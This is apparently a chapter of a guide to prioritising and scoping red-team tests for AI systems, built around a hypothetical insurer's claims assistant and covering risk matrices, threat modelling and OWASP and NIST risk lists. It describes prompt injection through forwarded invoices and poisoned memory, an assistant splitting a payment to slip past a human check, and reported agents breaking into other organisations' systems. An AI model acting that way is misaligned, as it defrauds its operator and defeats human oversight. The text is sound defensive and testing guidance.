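The problem with the insurer's matrix can also occur when the categories are evenly spaced. Suppose a team measures both probability and impact on a scale from 0 to 1, with five equal bins. A risk with a probability of 0.39 and an impact of 0.39 falls in the second bin on both scales and scores 2 × 2 = 4. A risk with a probability of 0.01 and an impact of 0.81 falls in the first and fifth bins and scores 1 × 5 = 5. The team therefore ranks the second risk higher, although its expected loss is 0.0081 and the first risk's is 0.1521, about nineteen times as large.

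This happens because the bins treat a probability of 0.39 as twice as large as 0.01, when it is 39 times as large. The lowest bin extends to zero, so a risk with near-maximum impact can still have almost no expected loss.

Cox, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found through mathematical analysis that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Many of the other pairs receive the same rating rather than a wrong ranking. But a matrix that rates 12 of 30 risks "high" is little help to a team that has time to test only five.

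Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe harms are also the less frequent ones. His example uses a two-by-two matrix, with a dividing line that can be set at 0.5 on each scale. Suppose that the frequency and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with frequency 0.70 and severity 0.05 is high on one scale and low on the other, so the matrix rates it medium. A risk with frequency 0.35 and severity 0.40 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.035 for the first risk and 0.14 for the second, so the risk rated low is four times as large. Every risk rated medium is in fact smaller than every risk rated low, so a team would do better by choosing at random.

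Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this criticism on real data. For twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, they used Canadian figures on how common each was and rated the severity themselves. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. The reversal that Cox described appeared only when the researchers added four artificial data points, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of those points medium, although their calculated risk was far below that of a virus it rated low.

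They found that the low category covered risks differing by a factor of a thousand. They concluded that people should keep using risk matrices, but to inform decisions rather than determine them.

The blood study is only one case, and its matrix was probably better than most because its categories were logarithmic, with each step about ten times the one before. Adding two ratings on such a scale roughly corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities, which puts the pair of risks with the nineteenfold difference in the right order. A company that wants to keep its matrix should switch to logarithmic categories first, because the change costs nothing. The categories would still be wide, so ranking risks of similar size would need another method.

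### The case for keeping the matrix, and the alternatives

Some people who run risk workshops defend matrices. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix prompts discussion, keeps participants on track and gives some consistency, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Elsewhere, Talbot objects that critics study a poorly defined matrix without the information people bring to it in practice. He compares this to establishing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug.

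Cox's mathematics doesn't settle how much damage matrices do, because an experienced claims handler would notice if a tactless email outranked fraud, and the team would change the score. But that correction would come from the handler's knowledge, and a team could have the same discussion using a list of scenarios, without multiplying anything. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes guidance on workplace safety, similarly recommends spending less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more on mapping out possible accidents and checking the controls that should prevent them. Cox noted in 2008 that little rigorous research had examined whether matrices improve decisions, so neither side has much direct evidence.

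One alternative is to estimate ranges. The insurer might put the yearly probability of successful fraud between 10% and 60% and its cost between 30,000 and 200,000 euros. The expected loss is then between 3,000 and 120,000 euros. A range this wide shows that the insurer can't justify ranking fraud above or below the leak of medical records. The team can safely rank risks whose ranges don't overlap. For the others, it can try to narrow the estimate that contributes most to the uncertainty.

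Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting these estimates from people. The organiser asks each expert separately for a range that they are, say, 90% sure contains the answer, then shows the experts one another's reasons and lets them revise. Asking separately matters because a group tends to settle near the first number a senior person mentions. The organiser can also test the experts on questions with known answers. If only half the true answers fall inside someone's 90% ranges, those ranges are too narrow.

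A more detailed approach breaks an attack into steps. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes work on a tool called RISKEE, which uses attack trees, diagrams of the steps by which an attacker could reach a goal. If hidden instructions survive the converter half the time, sway the model in 20% of those cases and then get past the payment tool in 10% of the cases that remain, an attempt succeeds 1% of the time. Testers can check each of these rates, which they can't do with a likelihood score of 3. However, a bad estimate at any step makes the result unreliable, and the calculation omits any route missing from the diagram.

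Risk rankings can check expert opinion against incident data. OWASP (2026) used both for its latest list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. According to ReversingLabs (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and automated classifiers found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that a practitioner vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

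The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, meaning false output that someone or something relies on. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. They voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP attributes this gap to teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

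That explanation is plausible, but the low count alone can't establish it. The count would also be low if few people attempted the attack, or if victims didn't notice or report it. A raw count also omits the number of systems at risk and the cost of each incident. The misinformation result gives the insurer a reason to examine wrong answers more closely, since its staff may have underrated them, but the insurer can't convert a rank on the list into the probability of a failure in its own assistant.

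### Why the riskiest item may not be the one to test

A test is valuable when its result could change what the team does, so even a perfect ranking of risks is not enough to decide what to test. If the team would make the same fix whatever the testers found, it can skip the test and make the fix.

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that the payment tool does not block duplicate claims, and that this weakness would cost 200,000 euros if left unfixed. A free test finds the weakness 80% of the time if it exists and never raises a false alarm, and a fix always works. How much is the test worth?

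Without a test, the insurer's expected loss from leaving the tool unfixed is 0.30 × 200,000 = 60,000 euros, so it should fix the tool if the fix costs less than that.

If the insurer runs the test, it has a 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% chance of finding the weakness, which it then fixes, and a 76% chance of a clean result. The weakness exists but is missed in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of all cases, so after a clean result the chance that it exists is 6/76, or about 7.9%. The expected loss from leaving the tool alone is then about 15,800 euros, so the insurer should still pay for the fix if it costs less than that.

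| Cost of the fix in euros | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 (fix it) | 5,000 (fix it whatever the result) | 0 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 (fix it) | 0.24 × 20,000 + 0.06 × 200,000 = 16,800 | 3,200 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 (fix it) | 0.24 × 50,000 + 0.06 × 200,000 = 24,000 | 26,000 |

In the last two rows, the insurer pays for the fix only if the test finds something, and it accepts the 6% chance of a missed weakness. The test saves money because in most cases the insurer avoids an unnecessary fix. The test's value peaks at 33,600 euros when the fix costs 60,000, the point at which the insurer would be undecided without the test. The value then falls to zero as the cost of the fix rises to 200,000, which equals the cost of the harm.

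A higher risk can make the test less valuable. Suppose the fix still costs 20,000 euros and only the probability of the weakness changes. At 10%, the expected loss is 20,000 euros and the test is worth 14,400. At 30%, the expected loss is 60,000 euros and the test is worth 3,200. At 60%, the expected loss is 120,000 euros and the test is worth nothing, because the insurer should make the fix even after a clean result.

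Real tests take time, so the team should subtract their cost from their value. If this test cost 10,000 euros, it would be worth running only in the 50,000-euro case. When tester-days are the scarce resource, the team can divide each test's value by the days it needs and run the tests with the highest value per day first.

A matrix can't produce this ordering because it doesn't include the cost of a fix or the accuracy of a test. Cox likewise argues that a company can't allocate its resources effectively from the categories of a matrix. In its rating method, OWASP advises fixing the most severe risks first and says that fixing less important ones doesn't help the overall risk profile, even if the fix is cheap. But a 5,000-euro fix that removes an expected loss of 60,000 euros saves far more than it costs, regardless of the other risks on the list. OWASP does consider cost elsewhere on the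 same page, where it warns against spending 100,000 dollars to prevent 2,000 dollars of fraud a year.

The calculation leaves out some good reasons to test. Fixes sometimes fail, so even the 5,000-euro fix may deserve a quick test afterwards. Testers may also find exactly where a weakness is, which makes the fix cheaper, or discover a different problem. A regulator may also want evidence that the insurer tested. But a test loses its value if nobody will act on the results, for example because management has already decided to launch on Monday with no changes.

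### Likelihood when the attacker adapts

Past frequency is a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack because fraudsters, unlike storms, adapt to a company's defenses.

It helps to split the likelihood into whether anyone will try and whether they will succeed. Whether anyone will try depends mostly on motive. OWASP's overview gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. A patient normally has no reason to fool it, but would have one if a diagnosis could bring compensation from a restaurant whose food supposedly caused the disease. Customers of the claims assistant always have a motive, because a convincing false document can bring them money.

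Testers can measure the second part, but they need to allow for repeated attempts. If a hidden instruction works 1% of the time, an attacker who sends 200 emails has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Emails cost almost nothing to send, so the insurer should ask how many attempts someone could make before its staff noticed.

Attackers also switch between routes. Suppose fraudsters can hide instructions in a text document or a photograph, and a successful attack by either route takes 10,000 euros from the insurer. Documents work half the time and photographs 30% of the time, so an attempt earns 5,000 euros on average with a document and 3,000 with a photograph. Fraudsters who want the most money will all use documents, and the insurer's records will contain no attacks by photograph.

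The insurer now improves its document filter, so that the attack works only 5% of the time and brings in 500 euros on average. If the fraudsters kept using documents, each attempt would cost the insurer 4,500 euros less. They switch to photographs instead, so the insurer saves only 2,000 euros per attempt. Fixing the photograph route to the same standard then saves another 2,500. The second fix saves more than the first, although nobody used photographs until the document filter improved. On its own, it would have saved nothing, because the fraudsters would have carried on using documents.

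A team should therefore treat routes to the same goal as one risk and ask which route would be most attractive to attackers after each planned fix. Anything ranked low only because attackers have an easier option should move up once that option is gone. Some fraudsters will give up when the best remaining route isn't worth the effort, so the insurer doesn't have to make every route impossible. But it can't count on them giving up until it has checked the alternatives, and it could start with a few hours of testing on photographs.

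### Catastrophes, small harms to many people, and new systems

Expected loss can rank rare catastrophes too low. Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that an attacker uses the assistant to copy the entire claims database, at a cost of 50 million euros. The expected loss is 10,000 euros, less than that of the tactless email, but a loss of 50 million might bankrupt the insurer, while it can survive many tactless emails. Also, nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 5,000 chance from a 1 in 500 chance, and at 1 in 500 the expected loss would be 100,000 euros, the largest on the list.

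The insurer should take such harms out of the ranking and give them their own share of the testing time. Some AI developers do something similar with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards. Because people can imagine catastrophes without limit, the insurer should require a plausible route from the system to the harm before it reserves any time. For the database, testers could first check whether the assistant can retrieve more than one customer's record at a time. If it can't, and the database itself enforces that limit, the scenario needs much less attention.

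Small harms to many people have the opposite problem, because each one looks trivial. The 72,000 euros of wrongful refusals might be 1,200 customers losing 60 euros each. A team that rates a single refusal will give it the lowest impact on the scale. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment that lists this as a limitation of matrices, which give no way to say how many low risks add up to a medium one. The team should add up the harm over a year before rating it.

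The insurer should also record who bears the loss. A wrongly refused claim costs the customer 60 euros and saves the insurer 60 euros, at least until somebody complains. An insurer that counts only its own money would record this risk as a gain, and many customers will never find out that the refusal was a mistake. The total can also hide how unfairly the harm is distributed. If most of the 1,200 customers write in a second language, the harm is worse than if the same number of refusals were spread at random. The insurer may not need a red team to find the wrongful refusals. A claims handler could review a random sample of closed cases, leaving the testers free to look for causes that the sample doesn't explain.

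A new system has no track record on which to base an estimate. The insurer can start with the nearest comparison, such as how often its human claims handlers paid false claims before it introduced the assistant. It should then widen the range of its estimate, because people will try things on a machine that they wouldn't try on a person, and a machine can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

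Early tests can narrow the range of plausible failure rates, but they can't rule out a low one. If testers run 300 typical conversations and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a system with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. At 40,000 conversations a month, that would mean 400 failures. For a new system, it makes sense to save part of the testing time until the assistant has handled a few weeks of real claims for a small group of customers, and then to redo the ranking using the results.

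## Threat modelling: who could cause which harm, and how

A team can only rank risks that somebody has already thought of, and threat modelling is the usual way to come up with them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". According to Tufts University, a group of practitioners, researchers and authors wrote the manifesto in 2020. Its four questions come from an earlier book by one of them, Adam Shostack:

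1. "What are we working on?" The team draws the system and the data that move through it.
2. "What can go wrong?" The team works out who could cause harm, to whom and by what route.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" The team decides which risks to test and which to fix straight away.
4. "Did we do a good enough job?" The team looks for what it missed.

A red team needs threat modelling to produce a few risk scenarios, each describing one harm, its cause and its consequence in enough detail for someone to design a test. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against depending on one gifted threat modeller and values collaboration over tools. A claims handler who has seen hundreds of forged receipts should therefore take part, even if she has never read a system diagram.

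### Drawing the claims assistant

Teams usually start with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. For the claims assistant, they could be these:

| Kind of element | In the claims assistant | Number |
|---|---|---|
| External entities (people or systems outside the software) | Customer, claims handler, bank | 3 |
| Processes | Converter, language model, payment tool | 3 |
| Data stores | Mailbox, policy documents, claims database, human queue | 4 |
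| Data flows | Incoming email; attachments to the converter; email text to the model; converted text to the model; search query; policy passages; database lookups and updates; customer record; payment request; bank transfer; held claim to the queue; claim to the handler; reply to the customer | 13 |

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The boundary between the customer and the mailbox is obvious, because anyone can send an email. The boundary between the language model and the payment tool is easier to overlook, because payment requests come from inside the insurer's own system. Through prompt injection, however, a request may contain whatever a stranger wrote in an invoice.

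Next, the team lists what it wants to protect. Security staff will think of the money, the medical and bank details, and a working mailbox, but they may overlook some of the people the system affects. The W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for people who develop web standards, adapts Shostack's questions and adds one about who may use or be affected by whatever is being modelled. For the claims assistant, this includes a travelling companion whose diagnosis appears on a customer's medical certificate. She has never written to the insurer and doesn't know that a language model has processed her diagnosis.

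Finally, the team names the actors in enough detail for testers to know what each one can and can't try. For example, "a man who knows his former wife's policy number but has no technical skills" is much more useful than "a hacker". The list should also include honest customers, employees, strangers whose documents customers forward, and the assistant itself.

### What STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS contribute

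Microsoft's STRIDE method helps a team go through a diagram systematically. It takes its name from six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: someone poses as another customer.
- Tampering: someone alters a claim record.
- Repudiation: a customer denies having asked for a change of bank details, and the insurer can't prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: the assistant reveals another customer's medical history.
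- Denial of service: a flood of enormous attachments stops the assistant from answering.
- Elevation of privilege: an email gets the assistant to make a payment that only a claims handler may approve.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) explains which threat categories apply to which elements. External entities are subject to spoofing and repudiation, processes to all six categories, and data stores and data flows to three each. The insurer's three external entities, three processes, four data stores and 13 data flows therefore give 3 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 13 × 3 = 75 combinations. For each one, the analyst consults a catalogue of more specific threats and discards those that the system's design rules out.

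This is tedious, but it makes a team consider threats that AI testers might overlook because they seem dull, such as missing records of who changed a bank account. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, adapts STRIDE by reinterpreting each category and rescoring severity for each scenario. The score for wasting a system's tokens, the units of text that a model processes, rose when the attacker no longer needed special privileges. Anyone with an email address can send text to the claims assistant, so the insurer should use the higher score.

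MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. A related catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, covers attacks on computer systems more generally. STRIDE helps a team work out what could happen to each part of a system, and the two catalogues add ways an attacker might make it happen. They also give testers common names for techniques, so two teams can tell whether they have tried the same ones.

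PASTA, the method that inspired OWASP's 2025 strategy, is broader than STRIDE or ATLAS. Its seven stages start with business objectives and end with an analysis of risk and impact. A team could use both within it.

STRIDE is much less helpful for finding bias and harmful content, because its categories mostly describe security breaches. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 4% of valid claims from customers who write in their first language and 9% from those who write in a second language. Every email comes from the right person and reaches the right place, nobody alters a record, and the system keeps running. A security analyst could check all 75 combinations without finding a problem. Each refusal may look reasonable, since the bias only appears when someone compares many of them. The analyst could also miss a cruel reply to a bereaved customer, because the system would have delivered it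 as designed.

### Actors who mean no harm

Microsoft's AI red team uses a framework that can describe both kinds of problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it an ontology, meaning a fixed set of parts for describing any failure. They developed it through work on more than 100 generative-AI products. It has five main parts:

- System: the model or application under test.
- Actor: the person whom the testers imitate.
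- Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps needed to reproduce it.
- Weakness: the vulnerability that makes the failure possible.
- Impact: the harm that follows.

The actor may be a benign user who triggers a harmful failure by accident. In one exercise, Microsoft's testers played an average user of an image generator. They asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, sent each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand. The weakness was bias in the model, and the impact was content that could reinforce stereotypes. In another, testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

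The framework still shows its origins in security. Microsoft's record of the exercise in which testers played distressed users includes the tactic "Defense Evasion", although someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts isn't trying to evade anything. The label probably does little harm if testers remember which actor they are playing. But a team that starts with a list of attack techniques and then looks for actors who would use them could easily leave out the distressed user.

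Scenarios with benign actors also need a different kind of test. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after one harmful reply, testers may not know why the model produced it or how often similar requests would produce another. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful. The insurer should therefore agree on what counts as a wrongful refusal before testing begins, and testers should send many versions of the same claim.

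### Choosing four scenarios

The Japan AI Safety Institute describes how to turn a diagram of information flows into a short list of scenarios. In step 6-1, the attack planner adds detail to the diagram from the planning stage. In step 6-2, the team identifies the information it must protect and sets the standard for each of the institute's safety topics.

In step 6-3, the team writes the scenarios and selects those with a high chance of success and large effects on the business and on safety. The attack planner outlines possible techniques. Data scientists, IT staff and security staff then judge how feasible each attack is, what it requires and how far the damage would spread. The system's manager, experts in the field and risk managers assess the effects on the business and users. Finally, the red team's leader decides what to test and records the reasons.

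The institute gives seven example scenarios for a chatbot that answers employees' questions from company documents. In one, which involves no attacker, an administrator accidentally uploads a document that the chatbot's users shouldn't see. In its example, the institute rates this scenario high for both feasibility and impact. It drops only one of the seven, in which a user exploits a mismatch between the chatbot's access rights and those of the documents. Nobody managed access rights in the test environment, so there was no mismatch to exploit.

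The example also shows how a scenario can be dropped early. The team required only a low standard of fairness for this chatbot, so fairness did not affect the selection, although harmful output, including discriminatory remarks, stayed on the list. That may be reasonable for an office chatbot, but the insurer would need to require a high standard because its assistant decides who gets money.

The institute's feasibility scale also doesn't measure how often a harm occurs. An attack rates high if it needs no specialist knowledge and works with common tools. An honest customer needs no special knowledge or tools to be wrongly refused, so that scenario would rate high whether it happened once a year or a hundred times a month. For harms without an attacker, the insurer should estimate frequency instead of feasibility.

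Suppose the insurer's team writes eight scenarios and has time to test four. It drops the flood of enormous attachments because it would limit their size whatever a test found. It leaves employees who browse the claims database to the IT department, which already checks access rights. A claims handler can review a sample of replies to bereaved customers, and the team postpones a scenario about outdated policy terms. These four remain:

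| Scenario | Actor | What happens | Possible weakness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forwarded invoice | A fake travel agency | It hides instructions in an invoice, which an honest customer forwards. The assistant sends the money to the agency's account. | The model follows text in documents, and the payment tool accepts a new account | The insurer loses money and the customer isn't paid |
| The refused customer | An honest customer writing in a second language | She describes a valid claim in unusual words. The assistant refuses it. | The model misreads her, and no claims handler reviews refusals | She loses the money and may never complain |
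| The borrowed policy number | A customer's former husband | He emails from his own address and asks about "my last claim". The assistant answers. | The assistant looks up any policy number it receives | He learns about her medical treatment |
| The split payment | The assistant itself | A customer urgently needs 900 euros. The assistant sends two payments of 450 euros. | The payment tool checks each transfer, not the whole claim | The insurer loses its human check on large claims |

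Each scenario needs a result that two testers would judge the same way. The forwarded-invoice attack succeeds if the payment tool accepts a request that names an account other than the customer's. This test also helps separate weaknesses in the model from weaknesses in the payment tool. If the model submits a request naming the wrong account but the tool blocks it, the insurer has a problem with its model but hasn't lost any money.

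### What agents change

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that agents give models higher privileges and access to outside tools, which creates more ways to attack a system and increases the damage an attack can do. For each tool, the team should therefore ask what the worst thing is that the model could do with the permissions it already has. A hidden instruction in an invoice might produce a misleading email if the claims assistant could only write text, but with the payment tool, the assistant can also move money.

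Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. The claims assistant writes the outcome of each claim to the database and rereads it when the same customer returns. If it copies part of a malicious invoice into its notes, the text could influence another decision six months later. A test that ends with the first reply would miss this, so the team needs to draw the path from one conversation to the next and send a follow-up claim.

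Using more agents as checks can create a false sense of safety. Suppose the insurer adds a second agent to check payments, and each agent misses 10% of malicious invoices. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 1%. But if the second agent reads the same invoice, or a summary written by the first, the same text could fool them both, and the share that both miss could be close to 10%. Testers should attack the two agents together.

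An agent can also cause harm without an outside attacker, as in the split payment. Sinha and colleagues compare this to insider threats, where a company considers what a trusted employee could do with legitimate access. The comparison is useful because the team doesn't have to settle whether the assistant has bad intentions. The assistant might split the payment because it has learned to satisfy customers, and the insurer's human check would still fail.

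In 2025, Sinha and colleagues thought that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions appeared to pose very little risk, or to pose a risk only in artificial scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. A team now needs a good reason to leave the AI agent itself off its list of actors that could cause harm.

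### How much threat modelling finds

The best quantitative evidence on threat modelling comes from ordinary software. Scandariato and colleagues gave master's students about 50 pages of documentation for an online newspaper publishing system and asked them to apply STRIDE. Two of the researchers then compared the students' reports with the applicable threats in Microsoft's catalogue. In the study's third year, the students analysed a version with login and access controls, and only one researcher marked the reports.

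| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
| Average size of the diagram | 14 elements | 47 elements |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Applicable threats that teams found | 36% | 31% |

Most of the threats the teams reported were correct, but they missed about two thirds of those that applied and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found 8 of 60. The team that found 53 also reported 15 incorrect threats, the most of any team. For a red team, those errors would usually be worth accepting, because checking a mistaken idea does much less harm than overlooking a real weakness. The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found.

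The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students would have done worse without STRIDE. In the third year, however, the teams wrote security requirements before and after the analysis, and the later ones were more thorough. For example, the later requirements covered how the system should prove its identity to customers. There were only four teams, and the researchers treat this as a preliminary observation.

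The 36% is also generous when applied to AI. The researchers counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in Microsoft's catalogue, so a team could have found everything in the catalogue and still missed every social harm. But professionals with years of experience might do better than students.

The choice between versions of STRIDE may not matter much. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 master's students analysed a home monitoring system either element by element or interaction by interaction. The study found no significant difference in accuracy or in correct threats identified per hour, but it couldn't show that the two versions were equivalent.

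A better way to improve coverage may be to have separate groups work on the same system and combine their lists. If each group independently found 36% of the threats, two groups together would find 59% (1 − 0.64²) and three would find 74%. The real gain would probably be smaller because groups tend to miss some of the same threats. For instance, the teams in the newspaper study overlooked more denial-of-service threats than any other kind.

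There is less evidence about AI systems. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found 337 candidate studies, but only eight met its criteria, and four of those dealt with generative AI. It then applied three of the threat modelling methods to a small company's system, which uses language models to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and write market reports. The system had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows.

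The researchers compared the results with OWASP's list of ten main risks. Each method covered some of the risks, but the methods found different threats and gave little help with software supply chains or human-centred security problems. Both gaps would matter to the travel insurer, which rents its language model from another company and whose claims handlers rely on the model's summaries. The researchers studied only one system and measured coverage of a published list, so the study can't show how many of the system's real weaknesses the methods missed.

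Language models can also draft threat models, but there is little evidence that they do it well. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight fairly small models could sort six threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's categories. Across 52 combinations of models and settings, larger models generally did better, but not well enough for the researchers to consider them reliable. Some models invented categories or gave explanations that contradicted their answers. The study tested only this sorting task, and its results may not apply to today's most capable models.

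*ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to draft attack trees. A panel of language models scored its output, and a judge from a different model family came within one level of the panel's score 97.6% of the time. However, the developers didn't measure how often the tool invented threats, and two models could easily both rate an invented threat as plausible.

The insurer could still use a language model to suggest possible threats, because the students' main problem was overlooking them. A claims handler and an engineer could then remove any that make no sense. Using the model to exclude threats would be riskier, since people might never review the ones it left out.

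### Realistic attackers and social harms

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams neglect realistic threat models. Because these teams often don't say who the attacker is, they may spend weeks on attacks nobody would bother with and miss simpler ones. For example, critics complain that research on getting models to produce forbidden content often ignores whether someone could find the same content with a web search.

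A fraudster who can forge a convincing receipt with a photo editor has little need to hide instructions for the insurer's claims assistant. If the insurer tests only for hidden instructions, its assistant may become very good at resisting them while the insurer keeps paying for forged receipts. Sinha and colleagues recommend writing down a specific threat model and basing attacker profiles on reports of real attacks and the system's own records.

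They support their argument with a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported preparing the exercise with the system's owner, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. This is good evidence of a gap in published research but weaker evidence of one in company practice, because researchers writing about a new attack have little reason to describe how a team agreed its scope. Microsoft's testers, for example, did scan the services behind a video-processing application before attacking it.

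The opposing argument is that security-style modelling misses social harms. Security teams traditionally look for an adversary who damages an organisation. A biased decision may involve no adversary, and the organisation may gain from it, as an insurer does when it wrongly refuses a claim. A team that starts with attackers and company assets could therefore follow its method correctly and never write a scenario about the customer whose claim was refused.

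Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that AI creates psychological and social risks beyond those of traditional security, and they recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about them. They also discuss the objection that AI differs so much from other software that methods borrowed from security would impose the wrong structure on a young field, and they reply that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and other software.

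That reply works for the forwarded invoice, but the refused customer isn't an adversary and isn't looking for a weakness. There is also some evidence that testers overlook people like her. Weidinger and colleagues found that conversations about advice were much more common among those that real users flagged than in the red-teaming datasets.

The insurer can use one threat model for both kinds of harm if it lists affected people alongside assets and includes honest actors, but it needs different information for each. Fraud investigators can help it build a realistic profile of the fake travel agency. To learn about refused customers, it should read complaints, talk to people who gave up on their claims and compare refusal rates between groups of customers.

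## Checklists of risks: what they catch and what they miss

A team can model threats carefully and still overlook obvious ones, as did the students who found only about a third of the applicable threats. A checklist is an easy safeguard against this because anyone can go through it item by item. But practitioners use the word "checklist" for four different things, and only one of them describes what testers should try.

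### Four things called a checklist

- A taxonomy of harms names what could go wrong. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile for generative AI also known as AI 600-1, defines 12 risks, including "data privacy". A tick shows at most that somebody considered the risk.
- A list of tests names what testers should try. OWASP's 2025 guide has more than 200 items of this kind, such as checking whether a content filter works equally well in several languages. A tick shows that somebody tried something.
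- A list of process steps gives the order of work. The same guide has 11 steps, from scoping to reporting on the retests that follow a fix. A tick shows that the step took place.
- A baseline of required controls sets out what an organisation must have or do. One example is Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against some copyright claims. According to OWASP, start-ups must red-team for security, copyright problems and content abuse under its terms. A tick shows that the company met the requirement, but not that its safeguards work.

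Suppose the travel insurer keeps a spreadsheet with a row for "sensitive information disclosure". The compliance officer looks for a matching control in OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. She chooses restricted database access, which the insurer already has, and ticks the row. The project manager ticks "execution of testing" because testers spent a week sending forged invoices. The final report then describes the risk as covered.

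Both ticks are accurate, but nobody has emailed the claims assistant from a stranger's address to ask about a customer's medical claim. The database restriction wouldn't stop that attack, because the assistant has permission to read every record.

One test can also count towards several checklist items. A forged invoice that gets the assistant to pay a stranger involves prompt injection and excessive agency from one OWASP list, and goal hijack and tool misuse from another, so this one test could mark four items as covered.

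The simplest remedy is for the insurer to replace "covered" with a record of the exact test, the version of the assistant, the number of attempts and the result for each item, or with "not tested". The number of attempts matters because a prompt that fails at first may succeed when testers repeat it, as OWASP points out. OWASP also warns that a model can pass most of an automated tool's tests and still be insecure.

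### What the main lists contain

NIST's 12 risks are the broadest of the main lists:

1. Easier access to information or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. Confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents with confidence
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Leaks or misuse of personal data
5. Environmental damage from the computing that models need
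6. Harmful bias, or outputs that become too uniform
7. Poor arrangements between people and AI, such as excessive trust or emotional attachment
8. Large-scale misinformation and disinformation
9. Information security, including AI that helps hackers and AI that gives them a new target
10. Violations of intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive imagery
12. Components from suppliers that nobody has properly checked or can trace

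NIST included only risks that already had evidence in 2024, and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. It also acknowledged that some risks are unknown. None of the 12 entries deals directly with an agent that exceeds its instructions, as some OpenAI and Anthropic agents have since done.

OWASP's 2026 list for applications built on language models is mostly about security. Invicti gives the ranks for both years; the examples are invented.

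| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What it could mean for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | An invoice contains instructions to the model |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A stranger learns about a customer's illness |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can delete claims, though its job never requires it |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The insurer installs a converter that someone has tampered with |
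| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the model's training data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One email sets off hundreds of expensive operations |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant tells a customer that her policy covers an operation when it doesn't |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A customer extracts the assistant's standing instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A planted document appears whenever the model searches for baggage rules |
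| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A reply contains code that runs on a claims handler's computer |

A risk can fall in the rankings without becoming smaller. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. The engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

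The numbering can also mislead because it changes between editions. In the 2025 edition, item 7 was "system prompt leakage". OWASP has since broadened and renamed that item and moved it to number 8, and item 7 is now misinformation. "LLM07 tested" in a report could therefore refer to either of two unrelated problems, so testers should always give the edition.

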